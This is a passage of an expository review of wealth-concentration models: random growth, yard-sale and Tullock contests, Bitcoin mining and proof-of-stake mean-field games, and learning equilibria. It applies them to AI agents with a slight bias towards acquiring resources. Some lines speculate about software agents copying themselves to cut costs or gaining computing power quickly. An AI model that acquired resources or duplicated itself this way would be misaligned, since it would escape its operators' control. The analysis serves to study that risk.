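All the agents in this table are identical, and none has wealth as a goal. The average growth rate does not appear in the formula for the exponent, so if a shared bias made every agent's wealth grow slightly faster, total wealth would rise but the shares would stay the same. A shared bias towards hoarding would lower J and so increase concentration slightly. If all agents spent 0.9 per cent of their wealth instead of 1 per cent, the exponent would fall from 2 to 1.9, the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.50 to 0.52, and the share of the top 1 per cent would rise from 14 to 15 per cent.

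The exponent is always above 1 here, so no single agent keeps a noticeable share of a very large population's wealth. *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* (2026) likewise describes the fully connected model as having broad wealth distributions but no condensation. The absence of condensation depends on the mean-field assumption that everyone trades with everyone. Bouchaud and Mézard also simulated a random network in which each agent has four trading partners on average. The exponent fell below 1 when J/σ² was less than about 0.3, and a few agents then held a finite fraction of all wealth. At the same ratio, the mean-field formula gives an exponent of 1.3 and no condensation. Inequality is far more extreme if agents trade only with their neighbours along a line, where the ratio of the largest fortune to the median grows like e^√N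 with the number of agents N.

A mean-field model can therefore miss condensation that would occur on a sparse network. Whether AI agents trade on one open market or each deal with a few partners may matter more than whether they are slightly greedy.

Some of this literature uses "condensation" in a weaker sense. *Bouchaud-Mézard model on a random network* (2012) uses it to mean that the variance of wealth is infinite, which happens in the mean-field case whenever the exponent is 2 or less and doesn't require a dominant agent. A fixed total can cause condensation in the stricter sense. In *Wealth Condensation in Pareto Macro-Economies*, one agent holds a finite share of the total once average wealth exceeds a critical level.

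In Bouchaud and Mézard's mean-field model, rich agents do not stay rich forever. With an exponent of 2, fortunes turn over on a time scale of about 100 years. The yard-sale model without redistribution has a permanent winner, so two populations with the same level of inequality can differ greatly in how long their richest agents stay on top.

### How long a heavy tail takes to form

The long-run distribution may take so long to appear that it is irrelevant in practice. Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016), in *The Dynamics of Inequality*, calculate how quickly populations with random growth approach it. Their main subject is income, but they note that the results apply to wealth as well. If incomes have a lower bound, drift downward on average and belong to agents that never retire, the distance from the long-run distribution eventually shrinks at the rate

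$$\lambda=\frac{\alpha^2 s^2}{8}$$

per year, where s² is the yearly variance of random growth. More unequal distributions therefore take longer to form. In Bouchaud and Mézard's example, s² is 0.02, so the distance halves every 31 years for an exponent of 3, every 69 years for an exponent of 2 and every 229 years for an exponent of 1.1.

Retirement speeds this up because newcomers replace people whose incomes reflect the old conditions. With working lives of 30 years, Gabaix and colleagues find a half-life of about 20 years for the whole distribution, 40 years for average income and up to 100 years for measures that give the most weight to top incomes. They also tested whether greater volatility could explain the rise in top incomes in the United States since the 1970s. Raising the variance from 0.01 to 0.025 produced a far slower rise than the one observed, and adding sudden jumps in income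 did not improve the match.

A special case shows why the top of the income distribution is slowest to change. Suppose there is no luck and incomes grow at a constant rate until people retire. If the growth rate rises to 2.2 per cent a year, the slope of the distribution at ten times the starting income does not change for 105 years, because someone who starts under the new conditions takes that long to reach that income.

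Gabaix and colleagues find two changes to the model that make inequality rise quickly. Some people's incomes can grow much faster than others' for a time, or incomes can grow faster for those who already earn more. The first resembles the patient minority of savers, and the second an advantage for the rich. The speed at which inequality rises is therefore a better clue to its cause than its level. If holdings became concentrated much faster than their volatility could explain, the likely causes would be lasting differences between agents or an advantage for those with larger holdings.

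For software agents, these time scales could be far shorter. If their holdings varied as much in a day as holdings vary in a year in Bouchaud and Mézard's example, a half-life of 69 years would become 69 days.

### Games that produce unequal wealth

Agents in the models so far follow fixed rules. *Evolution of the distribution of wealth in an economic environment* (Degond, Liu and Ringhofer, 2013) reinterprets Bouchaud and Mézard's model as a mean-field game. Each agent has a cost that depends on the differences between its own wealth and that of its trading partners. It adjusts its wealth in the direction that lowers this cost fastest, treating the others' wealth as fixed, while its wealth also changes through random gains and losses. The long-run wealth distribution is a Nash equilibrium if the cost also includes a term for this randomness.

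If the cost is proportional to the square of the difference in wealth, the tail exponent is 1 + κ/d, as in the earlier formula, where κ is how often agents trade and d measures volatility. Taken literally, this cost is lowest for each agent when its wealth equals its partner's, yet the population still develops a Pareto tail. A shared bonus for holding resources would add the same constant to every agent's rate of accumulation. Total wealth would grow, but the constant would become negligible relative to average wealth, so the exponent would stay the same in the long run.

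Degond and colleagues warn that the squared cost may be misleading because it is a special case in which agents respond only to average wealth. They leave open whether other costs allow several equilibria. *Evolution of wealth in a nonconservative economy driven by local Nash equilibria* (Degond, Liu and Ringhofer, 2014) presents a later version of the model, in which total wealth can grow or shrink and agents trade more when the market is more predictable. The same family of distributions appears for particular choices of the cost.

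In *A Model of Wealth Accumulation* (Gibaud and Weibull, 2018), random pairs of agents come across an opportunity worth v, and each agent either cooperates or fights for it. Two cooperators split the value, and a fighter takes everything from a cooperator. If both fight, one wins v and the other loses c. When v is less than c, in equilibrium each agent fights with probability v/c. Agents also lose all their wealth from time to time.

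In a simulation with 2,000 agents, v = 2 and c = 4, average wealth was 10.1 but the median was only 6. Gibaud and Weibull then let wealthier agents win fights more often. Poorer agents yielded to richer ones, which avoided many costly fights, and average wealth rose from 10.2 to 16.6. The standard deviation rose from 13.8 to 16.9, which they describe as an increase in inequality. But the ratio of the standard deviation to the average fell from 1.35 to 1.02, so wealth became proportionally more equal even though the rich became more secure in their position.

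An acquisitive bias can make everyone poorer in this game. If all agents in the original version valued each opportunity at 2.1 instead of 2, they would fight with probability 0.525 instead of 0.5, and average wealth would fall by about 10 per cent.

*Wealth Concentration and Pareto Tails in Stochastic Mean Field Economies* (Zou, 2025), a working paper from the Central University of Finance and Economics in China, comes closest to a standard mean-field game. Agents choose how much to consume over an infinite horizon while luck affects the productivity of their capital. They value wealth only for the consumption it allows. The long-run wealth distribution has a Pareto tail whose exponent depends on productivity and volatility, and the Gini coefficient exceeds 0.7 for parameters that Zou considers realistic. The yard-sale model also produces high inequality, but redistribution is decisive there,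 whereas Zou finds that wealth taxes have little long-run effect. Zou's agents have quadratic utility, so beyond some level they gain nothing from consuming more, which is an unusual assumption about the very rich.

### The objection that nobody chose the rules

Economists can object that the yard-sale model assumes its conclusion, because it forces agents to keep betting. A poorer agent that cares about proportional changes in its wealth would refuse. It could also split its stake of 20 per cent of its wealth over 100 independent bets, which would reduce its typical loss from 2 per cent per round to 0.02 per cent.

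Boghosian and colleagues reply that the bets stand for mistakes. Wealth changes hands in a trade only when one agent pays too much. They also show that different rules for the size of the stakes lead to the same equation, as long as the stakes are small. Their reply answers only part of the objection, since an agent that could avoid large mistakes would still do better.

Boghosian compares the model to an x-ray that strips away the messiness of the real world. The economist Gabriel Zucman told The Pudding (2022), a website of visual essays, that the model seems "relevant as a simple statistical model" of wealth. A version with a third parameter for debt matches the distribution of wealth in the United States over three decades to within a sixth of a per cent. But models in which people differ in patience can match wealth data too, so a good fit does not show that chance is the cause. The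 fitted values for 2016, a redistribution rate of 0.036 and an advantage of 0.050, would imply that 28 per cent of all wealth had condensed. No American household holds anything close to that, so the condensed part has to stand for a larger group of very rich households. Boghosian and colleagues say that the model needs to include production and consumption before it can guide policy.

A better reply is to derive the rules from choices, which works well for random growth. In *Supplement to “The Dynamics of Inequality”* (2016), Gabaix and colleagues derive random growth from workers who decide how much time to spend improving their skills, with some luck in the results. Their upper limit on the speed of convergence also holds when growth and volatility depend on decisions that vary with income, provided that both approach constants at very high incomes. Zou's agents choose their consumption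 and still produce a Pareto tail. So heavy tails do not depend on agents following arbitrary rules, but there is no comparable support for the yard-sale model's exact threshold.

The objection may also be weaker for AI agents than for people. Developers often train agents to maximize expected reward. If that reward is profit, the agent would always accept the bet that pays 20 per cent or costs 17 per cent, because it gains 1.5 per cent on average. A population of such agents would behave much like the yard-sale model, where most agents go broke and a lucky few hold what the others lost.

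## Contests for a fixed reward and the case of cryptocurrency mining

The remaining form of slight bias is overvaluing a fixed prize, such as a government contract or a newly issued bitcoin. The effect of this bias depends on whether all agents share it and on how quickly the cost of effort rises.

### A shared bias uses up the prize

Economists call the standard model a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. An agent's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total effort. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) writes the expected payoff of agent i as

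$$v_i\,\frac{x_i}{S}-c_i x_i,\qquad S=\sum_j x_j$$

where x_i is the agent's effort, v_i is what the prize is worth to it and c_i is its cost per unit of effort. Let s_i = x_i/S be its chance of winning. Another unit of effort raises that chance by (1 − s_i)/S, so an agent that takes part does best when

$$v_i(1-s_i)=c_iS$$

If n identical agents compete for a prize of value v, each wins with probability 1/n, and together they spend v(1 − 1/n). Ten agents therefore spend 90 per cent of the prize's value, and a hundred spend 99 per cent.

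If a prize is worth 100 but every agent values it at 105, each agent still wins as often as before, and total spending rises by 5 per cent. This shared bias leaves the agents equal but reduces what they hold. With ten agents, spending rises from 90 to 94.5. With a hundred, it rises from 99 to about 104, which is more than the prize is worth, so on average the agents lose money. In general, agents that overvalue a prize by a fraction b lose money once there are more than 1 + 1/b of them, which is 21 in this example.

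### When some agents want the prize slightly more

The result changes if only some of the agents are biased. Let the prize be worth 1 and effort cost 1 per unit, and suppose that m agents value the prize at 1.01. If only these agents competed, they would spend a total of S = 1.01(1 − 1/m). An unbiased agent that joined with a very small effort would gain 1/S per unit of effort at a cost of 1, so it stays out if S is at least 1, which happens when m is at least 101. With 101 or more biased agents, all the unbiased agents therefore stay out, however many there are.

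The table shows what happens in a population of 10,000.

| Biased agents | Chance of winning for each biased agent | Chance for each unbiased agent | Chance that some biased agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.0099% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0090% | 10% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 0.0050% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.0001% | 99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0% | 100% |

A single agent that values the prize 1 per cent more than the others do wins about a hundred times as often as each of them. As in Becker's model of patient households, a small difference decides who gets everything. With a smaller bias, it takes more biased agents to drive out the rest, and at 0.1 per cent it takes 1,001.

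Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, proved the general rule for agents with different costs. An agent takes part only if the percentages by which each cheaper rival undercuts it add up to less than 100. The rule also covers agents that value the prize differently, because valuing it 1 per cent more leads to the same behaviour as having costs about 1 per cent lower. In one of their examples, the cheapest agent has a cost of 1/2, the next 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. Only seven agents take part, however many there are, and the two cheapest between them win more than two-thirds of the time. They also cite a result by the economist Mark Gradstein that if costs are random, the fraction of agents that take part falls towards zero as the population grows.

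Winning the prizes does not guarantee a profit, however. The 101 biased agents in the table win every contest but earn nothing, because together they spend exactly what the prize is worth. A thousand biased agents lose money. But a lone biased agent does well, because it earns the same thin profit margin as the others on a hundred times as much effort. If operators copied whichever agents earned the most, this bias would spread until the profits were gone.

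### How quickly costs rise

All of this depends on linear costs, meaning that the thousandth unit of effort costs no more than the first. Suppose instead that effort x costs cx²/2. The condition for the best effort becomes v_i(1 − s_i) = cS²s_i, which gives

$$s_i=\frac{v_i}{v_i+cS^2}$$

With many agents, cS² is far larger than any single v_i, so an agent's chance of winning is nearly proportional to its valuation of the prize. No agent drops out, because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing.

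Between these two cases, the effect of a bias depends on how steeply costs rise. If costs are proportional to effort raised to the power k, a small agent's effort is proportional to its valuation raised to the power 1/(k − 1).

| Power k | How much more often an agent with a 1% bias wins |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 2% |
| 1.1 | 10% |
| 1.01 | 170% |
| 1 (linear) | about 100 times as often, among 10,000 agents |

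*Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023) uses a change of variables to show that rising marginal costs are equivalent to diminishing returns. For example, a contest with linear costs in which chances depend on the square root of effort is equivalent to one with quadratic costs in which chances depend on effort itself.

An agent may avoid rising costs by splitting itself into copies. If it divides its effort equally among ten copies, a quadratic cost falls to a tenth of its original value. If each copy has a fixed price and the agent buys the number that minimizes its total cost, that total is proportional to its effort. Arnosti and Weinberg raise a similar problem for miners, who can divide their hardware among false identities. Software agents are easy to copy, so linear costs may be more realistic for them.

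With increasing returns, even identical agents cannot all take part. Arnosti and Weinberg show that if an agent's chance of winning is proportional to its effort to the power α, each participant must win with probability at least 1 − 1/α. With α = 1.05, at most 21 agents can take part. A slight cost advantage then matters less than entering early. In one of their equilibria, 21 agents share the prize, and an outsider with costs 4.5 per cent lower than theirs still does better by staying out.

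### A mining game

Bitcoin mining closely resembles a Tullock contest with linear costs. Miners, meaning computers or the people and firms that run them, compete to add the next block of transactions to a public ledger. The first to solve a puzzle by guessing wins and receives new bitcoins. The number of guesses per second is called the hash rate. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that someone wins about every ten minutes, however much computing power the miners use. Extra computing power therefore changes who wins but not how many bitcoins there are to win.

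Li, Reppen and Sircar (2019), in *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining*, turned this into a mean-field game. Each miner has some wealth, chooses a hash rate a and pays ca for electricity. It wins rewards worth p at the rate

$$\lambda=\frac{a}{D\,(a+M\bar a)}$$

where D is the average time between rewards, M is the number of other miners and ā is the average hash rate. The miner maximizes its expected utility from the wealth it has on a fixed final date.

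Li and colleagues include the miner's own hash rate in the total used to calculate its share of the reward, although one miner among a thousand hardly affects that total. If they left it out, revenue and costs would both be proportional to the miner's hash rate, so the best choice would be to mine nothing or as much as possible. A contest with linear costs therefore fits poorly into mean-field theory, which normally ignores an agent's effect on the total.

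Let w be the amount of money that would be as good for the miner as winning one reward. This is less than p if the miner dislikes risk. The best hash rate is

$$a=-M\bar a+\sqrt{\frac{M\bar a\,w}{Dc}}$$

or zero if this is negative. It is the earlier contest condition again, with w in place of v_i.

Li and colleagues find the equilibrium with the usual loop of guesses and best responses, starting with a guess for the average hash rate over time. In each round they move the guess only a thousandth of the way towards the new result, because with a thousand miners a small error in the average becomes a large error in the total.

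### When wealth does and does not matter

In the simplest version, miners can borrow without limit and have exponential utility, which means that their attitude to a bet of a given size does not depend on how rich they are. If γ measures their aversion to risk, a reward is worth

$$w=\frac{1-e^{-\gamma p}}{\gamma}$$

to every miner. With γ = 0.1, a reward of 3 is worth about 2.6. All miners then choose the same hash rate and win equally often on average, so any new differences in wealth come from luck.

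In the other, more realistic version, miners have to stop when they run out of money. They also have power utility, so a given risk worries them less as they get richer. Li and colleagues solved this version numerically with M = 1,000 and a reward of 3. The miners' starting wealth is around 90, with a standard deviation of 5. If time is measured in days, the parameters correspond to one reward every ten minutes for 90 days.

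Richer miners now mine more, and those with wealth below about 80 stop mining. The fraction of miners with wealth above 100 rises from about 2 to 18 per cent, and their share of profits rises from 4 to 41 per cent, which Li and colleagues call "the rich get richer". Most other miners lose money, and many drop out.

The increase from 2 to 18 per cent is weak evidence for that description. If all miners had the same hash rate, each would win about 13 rewards on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6 rewards, or about 11 units of wealth. Even if miners made no profit on average, this much random variation would leave about a fifth of them with more than 100 units of wealth.

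The profit shares are better evidence. Every ordinary miner earns the same profit per unit of computing power, so the richest 18 per cent, who earn 41 per cent of the profit, also do 41 per cent of the mining. Each of them mines about three times as much as a typical poorer miner, up from twice as much at the start.

This is again because a tiny difference in valuation has a large effect. With the utility function that Li and colleagues use, a reward of 3 is worth 2.956 to a miner with wealth of 80 on the final date and 2.965 to one with 100, a difference of only 0.3 per cent. But if miners with 80 are about to drop out, the contest formula gives a miner with 100 about 0.3 per cent of all rewards, three times the average. Wealth in this model therefore acts like a slight unequal bias.

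Mining more does not make the rich much richer on average, though. If miners drop out at 80, they spend a total of 2.956 per reward, leaving a profit of about 1.5 per cent. Over 90 days, an average miner could expect to gain less than 1 unit and a rich one less than 2, while luck typically moves wealth by more than 10. Most of the change in the wealth distribution therefore comes from luck and from unlucky miners dropping out.

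Li and colleagues find that a higher bitcoin price increases the concentration. Doubling the reward from 3 to 6 raises the difference in valuation between miners with 80 and 100 from roughly 0.3 to 0.6 per cent, and also makes luck more important.

Whether more competitors reduce concentration in these results depends on the measure. With 10,000 miners instead of 1,000, fewer have wealth above 100 after 30 days, partly because the same rewards are spread over ten times as many miners. But the wealth a miner needs to take part rises from about 75 to 90, so competition shuts more miners out.

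Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *A Mean Field Game Analysis of Consensus Protocol Design* (2021), which models a fluctuating currency price, most miners become inactive and rich active miners gain faster than poor ones. In *Mean Field Games of Control and Cryptocurrency Mining* (2025), García, Sircar and Soner proved that the mining game has an equilibrium. The main difficulty was ruling out an outcome in which nobody mines, since a single miner could then win every reward with almost no effort. They also solved the game with a different numerical method and again found that a small percentage of miners grow rich while most eventually drop out. They got the same result from every constant starting guess they tried, which suggests there is only one equilibrium.

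### A miner with cheaper electricity

Li and colleagues then added a miner with lower costs than everyone else, which makes it a major player in the sense described earlier. This miner is also rich enough not to worry about risk.

Competition drives the ordinary miners' total spending per reward close to the reward's value. Under the contest formula, the advantaged miner therefore wins about 1 − k of the rewards if its costs are a fraction k of theirs. With costs 10 per cent lower, it wins about 10 per cent of all rewards, while each of a thousand ordinary miners wins about 0.09 per cent.

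The numerical results are similar. As the miner's relative cost falls from 1 to 0.65, its share of the rewards rises from about 1 to 35 per cent. Its share of the profits is much larger because the other miners have almost no profit margin. It receives 86 per cent of the profits at a relative cost of 0.75 and 93 per cent at 0.65.

The case most relevant to a slight bias may be the one in which the miner has no cost advantage. The miner still wins about 1 per cent of the rewards, roughly ten times the average, which Li and colleagues attribute to its indifference to risk. It values a reward of 3 at 3, while ordinary miners value it at about 2.96. An agent could therefore seem more eager to acquire resources than others only because it is less cautious.

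### Pools and slow hardware

Real miners can avoid much of the risk by joining a pool, in which they combine their computing power and share the rewards. Bertucci, Bertucci and colleagues (2020), in *Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining*, assume that pools remove all of this risk. Under this assumption, a miner with 1 per cent of the computing power receives 1 per cent of the rewards, and its wealth no longer affects how much it mines.

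Their model tracks total computing power K, measured in up-to-date machines. Machines lose value at rate δ as technology improves, and miners buy new ones at a rate proportional to U, the value of owning a machine:

$$\frac{dK}{dt}=-\delta K+\lambda U(K)$$

A large λ means that miners can get new hardware quickly. A machine earns 1/K and costs c to run, so it is worth less when there are more of them. This makes miners rivals, and Bertucci and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium. From any starting point, computing power settles at the level K* that solves

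$$\delta K^*=\frac{\lambda}{r+\delta}\left(\frac{1}{K^*}-c\right)$$

where r is the rate at which miners discount the future.

In a mining model with two groups of miners that pay different prices for electricity, only the group with cheaper electricity survives if the price difference is large enough, but both keep mining if it is small. This seems to contradict the contest, where even a small cost advantage can drive out everyone else.

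The difference comes from how quickly miners can get hardware. The expensive group drops out if its running cost is higher than 1/K*, where K* is what the cheap group would reach by itself. The table applies this condition to Bertucci and colleagues' illustrative parameters: a running cost of 0.02 for the cheap group, r = 5 per cent and δ = 20 per cent.

| Speed of buying hardware (λ) | Electricity price at which the expensive group drops out, relative to the cheap group's |
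|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 times |
| 100 | 1.72 times |
| 1,000 | 1.11 times |
| 10,000 | 1.01 times |

When hardware is scarce and slow to arrive, the low-cost group cannot expand enough to push the others out. Rising costs protect weaker competitors in the same way. For AI agents, the corresponding question is how quickly a slightly more driven agent could get more computing power. The model tracks only each group's total, so it does not predict how unequal the miners within a group become.

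### Resources that run out

Wanting more has a different effect when agents start with all the resources they will ever have. In Chan and Sircar (2014), in *Bertrand & Cournot Mean Field Games*, firms sell from a fixed reserve, such as an oil field. The price that a firm receives falls with its own output q and with the average output q̄. Its best output is

$$q=\frac12\left(1-\varepsilon\bar q-\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right)$$

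where ε measures the strength of competition and ∂u/∂x is the value of keeping one more unit in the ground.

Without competition or random changes in demand, a reserve lasts until time t if its size is

$$x=\frac t2-\frac{1-e^{-rt}}{2r}$$

With a discount rate of r = 0.2, a reserve of 0.18 lasts 2 periods and one of 0.92 lasts 5. The larger firm starts with about five times as much but initially sells only about twice as much per period. Small firms therefore run out first, and the remaining reserves become concentrated in the firms that started with the most, even though no firm has gained any.

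Competition makes firms sell more slowly, but without random changes they still eventually sell exactly their initial reserves. A bonus for holding resources would also slow sales, because it makes a unit in the ground more valuable. Greater patience would have the same effect. If a firm with a reserve of 0.92 had a discount rate of 0.19 instead of 0.20, its reserve would last about 2 per cent longer. A firm slightly biased in either way would end up with a larger share of a shrinking stock because it used less. Carmona describes versions of the model in which firms can also explore for new reserves, so the total is no longer fixed.

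Chan and Sircar's results also suggest that a mean-field model can work for a very small population. They compared their model with an approximate solution for two firms, with reserves of 0.25 and 0.75. The firms were somewhat too cautious in the mean-field model, but their reserves followed similar paths in both.

### Mining in practice

In November 2018, Arnosti and Weinberg reported that four pools produced more than half of all Bitcoin blocks and six produced more than three-quarters. They argued that this concentration was a natural result of cost differences and economies of scale, and that it would probably last.

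A pool's share of computing power can, however, be much larger than the share its operator owns. Li and colleagues give the example of Bitmain, a Chinese company that ran two large pools. In June 2019 those pools had about 33 per cent of the world's computing power for Bitcoin mining, but Bitmain's own machines had accounted for only about 4.5 per cent the previous October. Ownership was still far from equal. A 2017 report by Garrick Hileman and Michael Rauchs, cited by Arnosti and Weinberg, estimated that eleven large mining organisations controlled more than half of all mining power.

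These figures describe the market from 2017 to 2019. The number of new bitcoins awarded per block has halved twice since then, so the figures may not match current shares.

Pools also complicate the comparison with theory, because miners join them to avoid risk, which weakens the link between wealth and mining in Li and colleagues' model. Pools can make miners' incomes more equal, but they also leave fewer people to choose which transactions to record. A group with most of the computing power could rewrite recent transactions or freeze someone's funds.

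The concentration of mining is also not evidence of what miners want, since cheap electricity, bulk discounts and better chips would all produce it among miners with identical goals. Large miners may also be able to win more than their share of rewards by delaying the announcement of a block they have found. Arnosti and Weinberg illustrate this with a miner that has 10 per cent of the computing power and gets 11 per cent of the rewards. Even this small gain is a form of increasing returns, which leave room for only a few miners.

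Li and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Dániel Kondor and others, which found that the balances of rich Bitcoin accounts grew faster than those of poor ones. This fits the prediction but does not test it, because the study used Bitcoin's transaction network, where an account can grow through coins bought or payments received as well as through mining. A test would need to track the wealth and computing power of individual miners, but large firms have often kept this information secret.

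### Rewards in proportion to holdings

Some cryptocurrencies have replaced mining with proof of stake, in which agents lock up coins instead of running machines. An agent's chance of adding the next block and earning new coins is proportional to the number of coins it has locked up. Ethereum switched to proof of stake in September 2022. Arnosti and Weinberg had suggested proof of stake as a possible remedy for concentration, because the price of a coin varies much less between buyers than the price of electricity.

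With proof of stake, agents no longer have to burn resources to compete, but the reward now depends directly on wealth. Tang (2026), in *Proof of Stake economy under centralized exchanges*, describes an agent's stake X by

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\nu+\frac{N'}{N-Z}\,X$$

where ν is the rate at which the agent buys coins, N is the total supply, N′ is the rate at which new coins appear and Z is the number of coins that nobody has staked. Without trading, every stake grows by the same percentage, so stakers' shares relative to one another stay the same. Proof of stake by itself therefore neither creates nor removes inequality among them, apart from luck.

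People who do not stake their coins lose share to those who do. Tang cites an estimate that about 30 per cent of Ethereum's coins are staked. If the supply grew by 1 per cent a year, stakes would grow by about 3.3 per cent and other holdings not at all. An acquisitive agent could also increase its stake relative to others by selling less, but the effect would be slow. If one agent kept all its rewards and another sold a tenth of them, the second agent's stake would take about 200 years at these rates to halve relative to the first's.

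Tang models stakers as a large population of identical agents that also trade coins on an exchange, and finds numerically that their stakes become less concentrated over time. The likely reason is that the cost of trading rises with the square of the amount traded. Tang's equations then imply that, except at the extremes, all stakers buy at the same rate regardless of their holdings. This makes stakes more equal only if stakers are net buyers. If agents with 1 and 9 coins each buy one more, the ratio between their stakes falls from 9 to 5, but if each sells half a coin instead, it rises to 17.

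The mathematics of staking is less complete than that of mining. Tang's proof that an equilibrium exists covers only short enough periods, and *Trading and wealth evolution in the Proof of Stake protocol* (2023) lists as an open problem proving that stakes become less concentrated. Tang also sees the results as partial support for the strategy of BitMine, a company that buys and stakes Ethereum's currency, although no single company can become a dominant holder in a model where every staker is small and identical.

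## Whether learning agents reach the equilibrium

Most of the models so far assume that agents already play the equilibrium, but software agents that learn by trial and reward start elsewhere. So the effect of a slight bias on the equilibrium matters only if learning brings the agents to the equilibrium, or at least close to it.

### Procedures for finding an equilibrium

*Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) reviews the main procedures. The simplest is repeated best response, the loop of guesses and best responses described earlier. It is sure to converge if each round shrinks the gap between any two guesses (a contraction), but Laurière and colleagues cite a result by Kai Cui and Heinz Koeppl that most games do not have this property.

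The loop fails, for example, in the shared-resource game with strong crowding (k = 4), where an agent's best response is to take 1 − 4x̄, or nothing if that is negative. The equilibrium is 0.2, but from a starting guess of 0, the loop alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

A simple remedy is damping, or taking partial steps, which was also used to solve the mining game. If each step goes a quarter of the way to the newly computed value, the guess in this example moves from 0 to 0.25, then 0.19, then 0.20.

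In fictitious play, agents respond to the average of all past populations. In the same example, they take 1 in the first round and nothing in the next four, so the average falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The best response to 1/5 is 1/5, so they have reached the equilibrium. Running repeated best response and averaging afterwards would give the wrong answer of 1/2, the average of 0 and 1.

Online mirror descent keeps a running score for every action. In each round, the agent calculates each action's value against the current population and adds it to that action's score. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. A single round has little effect, but an action that does slightly better for a long time ends up with almost all the probability.

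Fictitious play and online mirror descent both provably reach the equilibrium if agents dislike crowded states, which also makes the equilibrium unique, and if the population affects agents' rewards but not how their states change. According to *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024), after time t an agent could still gain an amount proportional to 1/t by deviating. However, these proofs assume that learning is continuous, with infinitely small steps. For fictitious play, they also cover only the average population, and the latest strategy may keep changing.

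If there are several equilibria, online mirror descent and a variant of fictitious play still have a weaker guarantee. Suppose a coordinator picks a past round at random and tells everyone to play as they did then. In the long run, no agent could gain by ignoring the coordinator and always playing the same alternative, a condition called coarse correlated equilibrium.

An analyst who runs these procedures knows how rewards depend on the population, but a learning agent has to estimate this from experience. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. After each action, it moves that action's estimate slightly towards the reward it received plus the future reward it expects from the next state.

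Mean-field Q-learning, which Yaodong Yang and others introduced in 2018, makes an agent's estimate of each action's value also depend on the average action of its neighbours. An agent with 100 neighbours that each choose between two actions can then track one average instead of 2^100 combinations. The original convergence proof assumes that every one-round game that comes up in training has an equilibrium that is either the best outcome for every agent or one where each agent benefits if others deviate. The shared-resource game has neither, since all agents would gain if everyone took less, and each loses if the others take more.

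Other proofs cover Q-learning for long-run equilibria. According to Yardim and colleagues, these proofs require a contraction and so much added randomness that the result has a lasting error. It also helps if the population changes much more slowly than the agents' estimates, because agents then have time to find a good response before conditions change. A designer can set these relative speeds in a simulation, but nobody controls them in a real market.

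### Agents that learn from prices

Light gives an example in which repeated updating fails even though the agents make no choices. There are two states, and each agent moves to state 1 with a probability equal to the fraction of agents in state 2. If 70 per cent of agents start in state 1, 30 per cent are there in the next period, then 70 per cent again. Damping the updates does not reliably fix this, because for a given step size Light can construct a similar example that still fails to converge.

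Light's own method works when agents respond to a single number, such as a price or an average. It uses the curve R(m) from earlier, which gives the long-run average if all agents expect m. The analyst tries the midpoint of the possible range as m. There is an equilibrium above m if R(m) is greater than m, and below m if R(m) is smaller. Each trial halves the range, so 20 trials narrow it to about a millionth of its original width. The method requires the curve to be continuous but does not require a contraction or a unique equilibrium. In another version, simulated agents find their responses by Q-learning, so the analyst does not need to know the reward function.

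This method makes the equilibrium easy to compute, but it does not show that a population would reach it. The method holds the market at a trial value until agents have fully adapted to it, which real markets do not do. In the two-state example, it quickly finds the equilibrium of 50 per cent, which the population never reaches.

*Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies learning to economies with booms and recessions, including Krusell and Smith's. The simulated households know their own budgets and how their incomes vary, but have to learn how prices behave. They base their decisions on current prices and ignore the distribution of wealth. The procedure solves the Krusell–Smith economy in 55 seconds on a single graphics processor, and its results closely match those of methods that assume fully rational expectations.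 Letting households remember past prices barely changes the outcome.

The households reach a restricted perceptions equilibrium, in which their forecasts fit the data but use only part of the available information. This is encouraging for models of AI agents, which would probably see prices but not one another's holdings. But Yang and colleagues present their procedure as a way to solve models and say it is not a realistic account of how people learn.

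### How many agents the approximation needs

Yardim and colleagues measure the error of the mean-field approximation by exploitability, the most that one agent could gain by abandoning the mean-field strategy while all the others keep it. For N agents and H periods, with rewards between 0 and 1 in each period, they prove that the exploitability is at most a constant times

$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1-L^H}{1-L}$$

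Here L limits how much a small difference in the population can grow from one period to the next. If L is below 1, differences fade and the error grows only with the square of the horizon. If L is above 1, the error can grow exponentially with the horizon. (When L is exactly 1, the bound is H³/√N.)

This exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which exploitability remains a fixed fraction of the largest possible reward unless N is at least on the order of 2^H. Ignoring constants, that is about a thousand agents for 10 periods, a million for 20 and a billion for 30.

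In this game, agents repeatedly move left or right, with probabilities that depend steeply on the current split. The mean-field model predicts an even split forever. But with a million agents, chance typically causes an initial imbalance of about 0.1 per cent, which grows roughly fivefold every two periods. The imbalance is large after about ten periods, and soon all the agents are on the same side.

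For long-run equilibria, the discount factor β takes the place of the horizon. If differences in the population never grow, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the bound. Without that condition, the error in some games shrinks no faster than N^(−log₂(1/β)). The table shows what this rate implies.

| Discount factor | Increase in the number of agents that halves the error |
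|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 times |
| 0.9 | 96 times |
| 0.95 | 12,000 times |
| 0.99 | 6 × 10²⁰ times |

The approximation can therefore be least accurate for very patient agents, which are also the most likely to accumulate resources. But these are worst cases. In Light and Weintraub's model of competing firms, other firms affect a firm's profit but not how its capacity changes, so small differences in the population cannot grow in this way.

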